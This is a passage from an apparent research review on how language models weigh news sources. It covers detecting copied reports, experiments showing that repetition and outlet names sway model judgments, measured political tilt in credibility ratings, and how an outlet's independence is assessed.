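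In 2009 Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, built a method of weighing sources around this kind of dependence. A later paper, *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015), gives the formulas. Suppose a question has one true answer and *n* possible false ones, and two sources are right with probabilities *A*₁ and *A*₂. If they work independently, they give:

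- the same true answer with probability *A*₁*A*₂;
- the same false answer with probability (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)/*n*, which is small because they have to pick the same one of *n* mistakes.

If the second source instead copies a share *c* of its answers from the first, they give:

- the same true answer with probability *cA*₁ + (1 − *c*)*A*₁*A*₂;
- the same false answer with probability *c*(1 − *A*₁) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)/*n*.

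Suppose, for illustration, that two sources are each right 80% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a source that copies takes 80% of its answers from the other. Copying then makes a shared correct answer 1.2 times as likely as independence does (0.768 against 0.64). It makes a shared wrong answer about 40 times as likely (0.161 against 0.004), so one shared mistake is about as strong a sign of copying as twenty shared correct answers.

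Using this requires knowing which answers are mistakes, which is what the algorithm is meant to determine. It therefore starts by giving all sources the same accuracy, estimates who copies whom, recounts the votes with copied ones discounted, re-estimates each source's accuracy, and repeats until the accuracies settle. The discount is a matter of degree. If five papers certainly depend on one another and *c* is 0.8, the first counts as one vote, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.04, and all five together as about 1.25.

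Dong and colleagues tested the method on lists of book authors from 877 online bookstores, checking 100 books against their covers. The most common list for each book was right 71% of the time. Weighting the stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, while discounting copies instead raised it to 83%. Doing both, and allowing for similar spellings, gave 89%. A vote among ten of the most-copied stores was right only 58% of the time, so the stores copied most were not especially accurate.

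A system that discounts copied reports still has to judge how reliable its sources are. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a search for the height of Mount Everest. The most common figure in the top results was 29,035 feet, but the correct one, from Wikipedia, was 29,029.

This method is harder to apply to news than to bookselling. The algorithm compares sources over many entries, and the bookstore analysis looked for copying only between stores that had at least ten books in common. Two outlets in a set of ten search results may share only one claim. A developer could compare whole archives instead and find that one paper often repeats another's errors. But Berti-Equille and colleagues warn that many sources copy in one area and report for themselves in another. A local paper that takes all its national politics from an agency may still have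 the best coverage of its own city council, and that coverage is what matters for a question about the rent law.

### How much news is copied

Metales and colleagues ran their detector on 200,000 English-language articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection it came from and left out many of the near-copies. Of the 12,243 chains of linked articles, about 7,500 spanned two outlets and 165 spanned more than ten.

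To find out why the articles matched, the researchers sorted 150 of the linked pairs by cause.

| Cause | What happens | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | Outlets print the same story from a news agency such as Reuters or AP | 52 |
| Same owner | Titles of one media group share their own articles | 40 |
| Syndication | Outlets license other content, such as columns or a network's reports | 22 |
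| Press release | Outlets reproduce the same statement | 8 |
| Aggregator | A site republishes another outlet's article | 1 |
| Detector error | The stories differ, but share text such as a paywall notice | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two authors then labelled 100 pairs from the wider set without seeing the drafts. They always agreed on whether a pair was dependent, but agreed less often on the cause. The causes overlap in practice because newspapers in the same group may all carry one agency story.

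Readers know about wire copy because it usually carries a credit, but it made up fewer than half of the real matches. Syndication and sharing between outlets with the same owner were together more common, so a system that looked only for agency credits would miss most of the copying. The detector's errors were easy to fix by removing lines that recur in at least 20 articles. After that, 97% of the remaining matches in the sample were real.

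Near-duplicates are easy to see, but reports with different wording can also share a source. Metales and colleagues cite a 2008 study of British national newspapers in which Lewis, Williams and Franklin found that most articles relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material. Reporters will have reworded much of that material.

### Whether models count copies as confirmation

Metales and colleagues tested how language models respond to copied reports. They invented people and outlets so that no model could already know the answer, then showed four models short reports such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima." The models had to judge each claim true or false. Each figure below is the share of 80 false claims that a model accepted.

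| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
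| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

These models were more than a year old when the researchers queried the Gemini pair in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, Microsoft released phi4 that December, and both Gemini models date from the first half of 2025. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are also small enough to run on a personal computer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the best current models would behave.

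Adding two reprints had a very large effect on Llama and phi4, which went from mostly rejecting the claims to mostly accepting them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, too small an increase to rule out chance. Flash's rate could hardly rise because it already accepted nearly every claim after one report.

Acceptance depended partly on the outlets' names. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was responding to the number of names rather than the repetition. phi4 responded to both. Putting famous names (Reuters, AP and BBC News) on identical copies left acceptance about the same for Llama and Flash and lowered it for phi4 and Pro, perhaps because rival organisations rarely publish the same sentence.

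The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since they had only the reports to go on. "Accepted false claims" therefore makes them sound worse at spotting lies than they were. The experiment measures how easily reports persuade them. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of claims with one report and only 4% with three copies, so the forced choice between true and false does not explain the result.

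The note about shared origin identified all the reports as reprints of one wire story. By the reasoning above, a model that took this into account should return to the rate at which it accepts a single report, but none did. Llama and phi4 behaved as if the note were absent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate dropped to zero, far below its 64% for a single report with no note, and it rejected all the true claims too. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that something was wrong. An accurate label on a sound agency story could therefore lead such a model to reject the story.

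The researchers also tested a false note saying that three copies were independent, and it did not significantly raise acceptance in any of the four models. This is reassuring, since publishers would have an obvious motive to write such a note. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) still gives a reason for caution. If a model learns where a message comes from only by reading text, anyone who can write that text can claim whatever origin is most likely to be believed. In the paper's arithmetic tests, nine models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when it came as a tool's output than when a user stated it. A note about a story's origin should therefore come from the software that retrieved the articles, never from the articles themselves.

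### Showing the model one report per chain

If a model ignores notes or overreacts to them, a developer can remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this on a model that keeps learning from a stream of news. A second model judged which claims the first should learn, and it saw either all the reports of a claim or only the earliest one from each chain.

In a simulated stream, each copied lie appeared once and was then reprinted ten times. Showing only one report per chain reduced the share of lies that each of the four judges accepted. The share fell from 57% to 33% for phi4 and from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while acceptance of true claims fell by at most about four percentage points. Flash improved least, as expected for a model that already accepts the first report.

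The same simulation shows why a newsroom's two-source rule works poorly as an algorithm. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the truths. Requiring two separate chains accepted half of the truths, because the other half had a single origin, but it still accepted 57% of the lies. That figure follows almost directly from the detector's recall. If the detector catches each reprint with probability 0.92, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 0.57, and a single missed reprint looks like a second source. The attacker can raise that chance by sending more copies.

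The text detector cannot catch reworded copies, so the researchers added a second test. A rewrite usually keeps the original's names, dates and figures, while a reporter who covers the event separately tends to add new ones. The test calculates what share of the names, numbers and quotations in the later article is absent from the earlier one. If less than 40% is new, the article counts as a copy. For example, a rewrite of the agency's rent story that mentions ten names and figures, two of them new, scores 20% and is added to the chain.

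The test caught 91% of plain rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It did much worse on ordinary journalism. When human reporters had worked from the same agency story or press release, it flagged only 17% of the pairs, because the reporters had added material of their own. That material does make the articles partly independent, but the test scores each article as a whole, and independence has to be judged claim by claim. An article may add a quote from a local tenant and still take its forecast from the same economist as the other article.

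The final experiment ran both detectors on 15,084 real articles, with the invented claims inserted into them and only Llama and phi4 as judges. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from:

- 57% to 9% for verbatim copies, a figure that flatters the method, since the same text detector had found those chains in the first place;
- 67% to 14% for rewrites;
- 67% to 34% for rewrites with invented details added to look like fresh reporting;
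- 62% to 61% for collusion, where two outlets made the same false claim without copying.

phi4 lost 2.4 percentage points of true claims in exchange. Llama lost ten, because repetition had been persuading it of true claims as well as false ones.

The collusion result is unsurprising because there was nothing to remove. Detecting collusion would require evidence from outside the text, such as who owns the outlets and when they published. Networks of disguised partisan sites are the obvious real-world example.

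### Why other experiments found no effect of copies

Three other studies from August and September 2026 also tested repeated evidence, and their results seem at first to contradict Metales and colleagues and each other.

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on questions about fictional events, giving them documents that contained the answer. Extra copies of a document barely helped. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of questions correctly from one document, 72.1% from five identical copies and 71.6% from five paraphrases. With five documents of different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, it answered 87.8% correctly.

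Each of these questions had one answer, which no source disputed. A model that got one wrong had failed to find the answer in the text rather than rejected it, and a second copy of a confusing document would not make the answer easier to find. Copies can still have a large effect on whether a model believes a claim, even if they have no effect on this kind of task.

Much of the gain from mixed documents may come from the encyclopedia entry that was always in the set of five, since some genres are easier to read answers from. Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity itself, but in their separate comparison on a slightly different set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.6% from an encyclopedia entry alone, which is most of the way to 87.8%. Documents can also differ in genre and still have one origin, as with a press release, a news story based on it and a blog post about the news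 story.

Kawada and Kellis found that models largely discount an identical repeat. They gave nine open models arithmetic problems with a message proposing an answer, and measured how far the message shifted each model's odds. A second, different message proposing the same answer shifted the odds further, but less than it would have alone. When the two messages were equally strong, the second added very roughly 30 to 60% of what the first had. A Bayesian would count both messages in full if the sources were independent, and would add nothing for a pure repeat. By that standard, the models handled repeats about right but gave too little weight to independent agreement.

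This result fits the table above better than it seems to, because in the arithmetic test the same tool sent the same message twice. The closest case in the questions about invented people is three copies from one outlet, which Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave no extra credit. It took three different names to persuade Llama. A model can also work out a sum itself and check the message against its own answer, which it can't do for Ta Tasken's birthplace or next year's rents.

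The remaining study, *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), varied the number of origins directly. It arranged evidence for invented claims as a network in which several paths can lead back to one observation, much as a paper's abstract, conclusion and a table can all report the same finding. The study compared one path, five paths from one origin, and five paths from five origins, with the same wording throughout, and asked each model how probable the claim was.

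| Model | One path | Five paths, one origin | Five paths, five origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-4B gave five copies almost as much weight as five origins, which is the failure that Metales and colleagues describe. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini became more confident with more origins and slightly less confident with more copies. These changes in confidence were separate from the ability to count origins, since Qwen3-8B reported all five paths as distinct origins yet lowered its confidence.

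When Wang and colleagues added one piece of evidence against the claim, four extra copies of the supporting evidence raised GPT-5-mini's estimate by 5.5 points, whereas copies had lowered it when there was no opposing evidence. The model's verdict did not change. Qwen3-1.7B's verdict, which copies had not affected before, moved towards "supported" in 69% more of the cases. Repetition seems to matter most when it can break a tie between conflicting pieces of evidence, a pattern that Schuster and colleagues also report for claims that contradict each other.

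Wang and colleagues then let the models explore the network themselves, with a limited number of steps. Redundant paths made all four models spend a larger share of their steps on evidence they had already seen. Labelling the origins did not help Qwen3-4B, and neither did telling it to count only distinct origins. Its accuracy stayed between 42 and 43%. Merging the copies beforehand raised it to 83%. Training the model to avoid repeats did slightly better on the invented claims, at 87%. But the trained model stopped early and missed evidence, and it was 3.6 points less accurate on real scientific claims than before training. As in the news experiments, changing the evidence worked more reliably than telling the model how to treat it.

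None of these studies tested a complete news-answering system, but the rent question shares three conditions that each led at least some models in the experiments to give copies more weight. Its sources disagree, the copies carry five different outlets' names, and the model cannot check a forecast.

Larger models may handle the five reprints well enough, as Gemini 2.5 Pro more or less did with identical text. The task is harder if some of the five papers have a language model reword the agency story before printing it. Hashing would then count each rewrite as a new origin. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of claims when the three reports backing them were identical, and all of them when the reports were worded differently.

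## Whether an outlet's name changes the answer

A system that recognises that five reprints carry one forecast still has to weigh that forecast against the others. If the right-rated outlet's prediction appears in the last sentence of the answer, its article may be poorly argued, or the model may give less weight to any text under that outlet's name. Swapping the outlets' names on the articles can distinguish between these explanations.

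### The swap test

A swap test keeps an article's text fixed, changes the outlet's name, and measures how much the system's treatment of the text changes. Let *P*(*t* | *a*) be the probability that the system selects text *t* when it carries the name *a*. The effect of using name *a* instead of name *b* is then:

*E*(*a*, *b*) = the average, over many texts *t*, of *P*(*t* | *a*) − *P*(*t* | *b*)

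The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that the name makes no difference on average. "Selects" can mean any behavior the tester wants to measure, such as citing the article, opening the answer with its forecast, or accepting its figure over a rival's. A researcher can read the probability directly from the numbers an open model computes for each possible next word, but has to repeat the question and count the selections when testing a commercial assistant.

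Measuring the effect of an outlet's name precisely takes many runs. Suppose the right-rated outlet's forecast opens the answer in 30 of 100 runs under its own name, and in 48 of 100 runs under the left-rated outlet's name. The measured effect is 18 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from 5 to 31 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. Even then, the result applies to only one article, which is why the formula averages over many.

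Many models favour either the first article or the last, so the tester has to run each comparison in both orders. A tester who changes the outlet's name also has to change any link that identifies the outlet. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested seven vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on screenshots of news articles. In four of the seven, a bare web address affected the credibility judgment more than the quality of the article's evidence did.

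### When a name should count

The strictest standard would require an effect of zero for every pair of outlets, but that would penalise a system for using good evidence. Suppose two outlets contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, and the model has no other evidence. One outlet is right 90% of the time on such questions and the other 70%, and their errors are independent. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Given that they disagree, the first is right with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, but a system that ignored the names would give each outlet a probability of 0.5.

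A system can therefore treat outlets differently and still be even-handed, as long as their records of accuracy justify the difference. To test for slant, one can pair outlets that have the same record but opposite political leanings, and average *E*(left, right) over the pairs. The records can't justify a difference within a pair, so any difference left in the average is uneven treatment.

This matching assumes that the accuracy ratings are not themselves slanted. Rating organisations tend to agree with each other, but they would also agree if they shared a slant. The matching also assumes that a single score describes an outlet well enough, although an outlet can be reliable on the courts and careless about economics. Finally, the test needs enough pairs. If outlets on one side have higher ratings on average, many of them will have no partner, and the test will not show how the system treats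 them.

Matching also assumes that a name carries no relevant information besides accuracy, which isn't quite true. A forecast that the rent law will push up rents is stronger evidence when it comes from an outlet that usually defends rent control, because that outlet had a motive to say the opposite. A tester can deal with this by using equal numbers of texts that favour each side, so that each name appears equally often on a text that goes against the outlet's usual position.

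In the final version of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, but no articles, and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. To account for the sites' accuracy, they subtracted the human experts' rating from the model's for 2,683 sites whose audiences had a known American political leaning. They then compared the results for left-leaning and right-leaning sites.

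Seven of the nine models, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini, overrated left-leaning sites relative to right-leaning ones by a statistically significant margin. Yang and Menczer report how strong the evidence for this tilt is but not its size in rating points, and with so many sites even a small tilt can be statistically significant.

Subtraction has a weakness that matching avoids. If a model's ratings bunch towards the middle of the scale, it will underrate every site that experts rate highly, whatever the site's politics. Experts gave left-leaning sites higher ratings on average, so bunching would make a model look biased against the left. Yang and Menczer found the opposite tilt, so bunching cannot explain it.

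The models' ratings agreed much better with one another (an average rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means an identical order) than with the experts' (0.50). Yang and Menczer suggest that the models share training text that describes the outlets. Some errors came from misidentifying a site. For example, five of the nine models took aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

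*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, 2026) reports consistently high agreement between three models' ratings and experts' ratings, though for only 47 American and German outlets. For the American outlets, all three models' ratings were closer to the perceptions of centre-left people than to those of other groups.

Models also rate outlets differently when they are assigned a political identity. When Yang and Menczer told nine models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites, and when told to identify as Democrats, eight favoured left-leaning ones. An assistant that adapts to stored information about a user's politics might therefore rate the same outlet differently for different users, although Yang and Menczer did not test this.

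### Real outlets' names on other outlets' stories

Khan and colleagues tested how models respond to an outlet's name when it is attached to an article, rather than on its own as in a rating. They had a language model write 25 pairs of short news stories, with both stories in a pair covering the same event, such as a Chicago concert that ended early because of rain. They gave each story in a pair a different outlet's name, drawn from 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right. They then asked twelve models which story better met journalistic standards.

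An outlet's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons that it won. If names made no difference, every outlet would win about half. If a model ranked the outlets in a strict order and ignored the text, the percentages would spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. Eight of the twelve models had standard deviations between 16 and 21, and the other four between 4 and 11. For most models, the spread was therefore more than half what judging by name alone would produce, in a task where the texts gave little reason to choose.

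Training after the initial stage affects these figures. Two of the models were built from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The version that Meta trained to follow instructions had a standard deviation of 19, while the version that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its own model had a standard deviation of 4. A low figure is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that always picked the first story would score close to zero.

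Khan and colleagues also ruled out the simple explanation that models favour outlets whose names often occur in documents that mention "journalistic standards". In ten large collections of training text, Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer but ranked high.

The researchers then turned to real news. AllSides, an American website, groups coverage of each event into an article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. For 3,855 events, the models had to choose the article that best met journalistic standards, under six conditions:

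- with the outlets' names hidden;
- with the names shown;
- with the names shown and an instruction not to be swayed by preconceptions about outlets;
- with the names swapped between left and right, between left and centre, or between centre and right (three conditions).

The models chose right-leaning articles less often than others even when the outlets' names were hidden, and showing the names widened the gap. The models selected right-leaning articles when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so a large part of the gap depended on the name rather than the text. The smaller models in several families chose more evenly. Khan and colleagues suggest that such preferences help explain the left-leaning skew that earlier studies found in models' news recommendations.

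The name swaps are good evidence that names matter, but weaker evidence of political slant, because the researchers did not match the outlets on accuracy. Their right-leaning group includes Breitbart News and The Epoch Times, and their centrist group includes Reuters and the BBC, so some of the difference in how those names were treated may reflect accuracy. The skew with names hidden is also ambiguous, because the articles may have differed in quality as well as politics.

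Liao and Cao give some idea of how much of a model's trust in an outlet's name may be deserved. They put the mastheads of eight British and American outlets on the same six neutral articles and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ranked the outlets much as Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, though with only eight outlets the true figure could be much lower. Its clearest error was to place the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, two British tabloids that the raters had the other way round.

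The same researchers then varied the evidence, with one version of each article citing named people and public records and another relying on anonymous sources and sensational wording. Changing the named outlet from a low-rated to a high-rated one shifted the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as improving the evidence. The model had roughly an 83% chance of answering "yes" for a badly sourced article attributed to a respected outlet, compared with 27% for a well-sourced article attributed to a disreputable one.

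The model's answer in the first task depended mostly on the outlet's name, which is reasonable because the question was about the source. When the researchers asked instead whether the article cited specific people, records or figures, the answer depended almost entirely on the text. The model's reliance on the name in the first task therefore did not come from an inability to read the evidence.

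### Telling a model to ignore the name

Results from the two studies differ on whether instructions help. Khan and colleagues told models to "focus solely on the quality of the article", but this did little to reduce the tilt towards left-leaning and centrist outlets and sometimes increased it. When Liao and Cao added one sentence telling their main model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, the effect of the outlet's name fell by 89%.

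The original questions may explain the difference. Liao and Cao had asked about the source, so their extra sentence changed the question to one about the article. The models in the AllSides test already had to choose the article with the best journalistic standards, so the instruction mostly repeated the task. If this explanation is right, a news-answering system should behave more like the models in the AllSides test, because it is already supposed to judge what the articles say.

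Using a larger model may not solve the problem either. Both studies found that outlet names had stronger effects on larger models, probably because larger models have learned more about each outlet. All the models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than today's best, so the trend may not hold for newer models.

### Kinds of source

Real outlets bring their politics and history into every comparison. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by inventing the sources as well as the facts. Their test works as follows:

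1. Take a table of facts about a fictional person, place or product, and make a copy with one fact changed. In one table Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986, and in the other on 14 August 1987. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs.
2. Show a model both tables without sources, ask for the disputed fact, and record the probability *P*(A) that it picks table A.
3. Give each table a source, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" for A and a social media user for B. Ask again.
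4. Subtract the first probability from the second. The source preference is *P*(A with sources) − *P*(A without sources).

For instance, if the registry's name raises the probability of choosing table A from 50% to 62%, the source preference is 12 points in the registry's favour. Subtracting the first probability removes the effect of any tendency to find one of the two dates more plausible. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results over all pairs.

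The study covered 13 open models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All 13 preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, followed by individuals, both named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. No model had circular preferences, such as preferring governments to newspapers, newspapers to individuals, and individuals to governments.

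Models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so large numbers alone didn't cause it. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

Nothing in the tables showed which date was right, so the best answer was often to decline. But when the researchers named the sources and added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave that option a probability of about 12% or less. The other four gave it between 40% and 56%.

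Ranking government sources first makes sense for a date of birth, because a civil registry holds the original record. It makes less sense for the rent law, because although the statistics office is a good source for past rents, a city government that forecasts the effects of its own law has an interest in the result. The experiment doesn't include a case like this, and it cannot show political slant because its newspapers have no politics. But it shows that a model can give a source more weight because of the kind of name it has, without knowing anything about the source's track record.

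### Repetition can outweigh the name

Schuster and colleagues then compared a table from the most trusted kind of source, a government agency, with repeated claims from the least trusted, social media. They presented the social media claim in three arrangements. The table below shows how far each one moved the models, on average, from their original preference.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift |
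|---|---|
| In two separate tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| In two separate tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| In one table that named two users as its sources | 6.2 points |

Every model switched to the social media claim in the first two arrangements but kept favoring the government's claim in the third. Adding a second supporter made little difference unless the text was also repeated, and repeating the text without a new supporter had almost as much effect as doing both. The earlier calculation showed that copies add little evidence, so the models were wrong here to give more weight to repetition than to additional support.

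In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, by contrast, Llama gave no extra weight to copies from a single outlet. No other source contradicted the claim in that experiment, and the model could reject it, whereas here the model had to choose between two conflicting claims.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard "simple repetition" weakened the effect, but it fully restored the original order only in the largest Llama model.

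Schuster and colleagues therefore tried training. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, learned to give the teacher's answers even when a table appeared twice. The training minimised this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher without repeat, student with repeat)

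*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the student's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises the student when a repeated table changes its answer. The researchers trained on 1,500 examples that used only newspapers and named people as sources, then ran a short round with the first term alone. They tested the student on government agencies and social media users, together with an instruction to consider credibility.

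| Comparison | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | Shift caused by repetition | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| | Preference for government, no repetition | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | Shift caused by repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| | Preference for government, no repetition | 3.4 | 9.1 |

For kinds of source not included in the training, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference in the first comparison. In the second, its preference for government nearly tripled from a small base, although the training was meant to preserve it. The instruction to consider credibility may have caused this increase, since the reported figures reflect both the instruction and the training.

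The remedy makes a model consistent, which is useful only if its original preferences were reasonable. A model that unfairly discounted right-leaning outlets would learn to keep doing so, however often a claim appeared. It might also learn to give too little weight to two newspapers that had each checked the same fact, because independent reports can look much like repetition. Schuster and colleagues tested one small model on tables with a forced choice, and they say the method may not carry over to realistic articles.

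### Changing the author instead of the outlet

A name can also change what a model predicts a text will say. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten descriptions of its author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The descriptions included "a person", people from China, France or the United States, and several AI models, and one version named no author.

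When no author was given, the models' average agreement with the statements was mostly above 90%, whichever model had written them. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese, by about 6 points across all topics and 24 on international politics. On international politics, it fell 14 points in Grok 2 and fewer than 3 in OpenAI's o3-mini, while the drop in Mistral's model was too small to rule out chance. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek's model agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author.

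One statement argued for recognising Taiwan as an independent country. DeepSeek's model gave it 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. A careful reader might instead give the statement more weight when it comes from a person from China, because someone who argues against the position they were expected to hold is less likely to be motivated by loyalty.

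The drop is hard to justify, because these statements were mostly opinions and nationality does not show how accurate a source has been. The experiment did not use outlets' names, but a news-answering system could make a similar error if it marked down a conservative outlet's article supporting rent control because the article did not fit the outlet's reputation. To detect this, a tester would have to report the effect of each name separately for texts that fit the outlet's usual position and texts that don't, since a single average could hide the error.

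### What models say they trust and what they act on

The easiest way to find out how a model treats outlets is to ask it, as Yang and Menczer did. Khan and colleagues asked the same models both kinds of question. The table gives the standard deviation of the preference percentages for the same 60 news outlets. A higher number means stronger preferences.

| Model | Asked to rank two outlets | Asked to choose between two stories |
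|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |

When asked directly, the first three models ranked the outlets in an almost strict order. Outlet names affected their choices between stories much less, and the size of that effect varied widely between models. Mistral-Nemo and Phi-4 would look alike if judged only by their answers to a questionnaire, yet names affected Phi-4's choices about twice as much as Mistral-Nemo's. But the smallest model showed weaker preferences in its ratings than in its behaviour.

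A model's stated preference can be the opposite of its actual one. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked to rank them, but favoured those with more followers when choosing between stories. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences for 15 pairs of source types in 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction and significantly stronger. In 38, about one in five, a significant preference reversed.

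The models also ranked the sources more similarly when asked directly whom they trusted than when choosing between conflicting facts. Their agreement was 0.77 in the first case and 0.59 in the second, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. A likely reason is that a direct question contains only the names, so a model relies on what its training text says about the sources' reputations. When there are articles to read, their content, their order and any repetition also affect the model's choice.

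The leftward tilt that Yang and Menczer measured in credibility ratings is a reason to test how models use articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect in an answer about the rent law. The AllSides swaps are closer to actual use, but they don't match outlets on accuracy. None of these experiments swaps names between outlets with similar accuracy records and opposite leanings in a system that searches and writes a full answer.

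A press release about Germani and Spitale's study, carried by the science news service idw, advises users to run the same question with and without the source's name and to treat a changed result as a sign of bias. This is a rough test, and one pair of runs isn't enough to show bias.

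## Whether an outlet is independent of those it reports on

In the swap tests, only a record of accuracy counts as a good reason to weigh two outlets differently. Readers usually also want to know whether an outlet has editorial independence, meaning that the people in the story neither control nor fund it. This depends on the subject as well as the outlet. The landlords' site is not independent when it reports on the rent law, but it would probably be as independent as any newspaper if it covered the local football club.

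An outlet without editorial independence can still be accurate. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), published by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the site had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in Michigan. Even if all 16 are true, they give readers no comparable coverage of McCann's opponent. NPR's *Right-wing “zombie” papers attack Illinois Democrats ahead of elections* (2022) covers a Republican counterpart, a set of printed papers that one candidate defended as full of "fact and truth". That may be correct, but Dan Proft, who runs the network behind the papers, also runs a political committee that supports Republicans.

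Political leaning is separate from independence. A newspaper that takes no money from any party can favour one side throughout its coverage because its editors hold those views, and checking its funding will not reveal the slant.

### What can be checked

Ownership is often the easiest part of an outlet's independence to check, because companies and nonprofits have to register. The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters* reports that analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, linked a group of new local-looking sites to the nonprofit American Independent Media. The nonprofit registered five days before the sites appeared, and a Democratic elections lawyer's firm filed the papers.

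Funding is harder to trace when donors can stay anonymous. CJR's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) found signs that a site promoting Democrats had ties to a group with undisclosed donors. That evidence came from a leaky advertising portal, and similar evidence is not always available. The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race, and Huo could not find out who runs them. The campaign arm of the House Democrats denied involvement.

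Even when nobody has identified the site's funder, a news-answering system could tell the reader that the site lists no owner and has written about only one candidate, since anyone can see both facts on the site.

Judging whether a state controls an outlet takes more than ownership records. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute, proposes three criteria: government ownership, editorial independence in practice, and press freedom in the outlet's home country. The memo classes the BBC as independent and Al Jazeera as "state-aligned", although both depend on public money. Al Jazeera formally belongs to a private foundation, but the Qatari government provides most of its funds and members of the ruling family run it.

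### Four kinds of source

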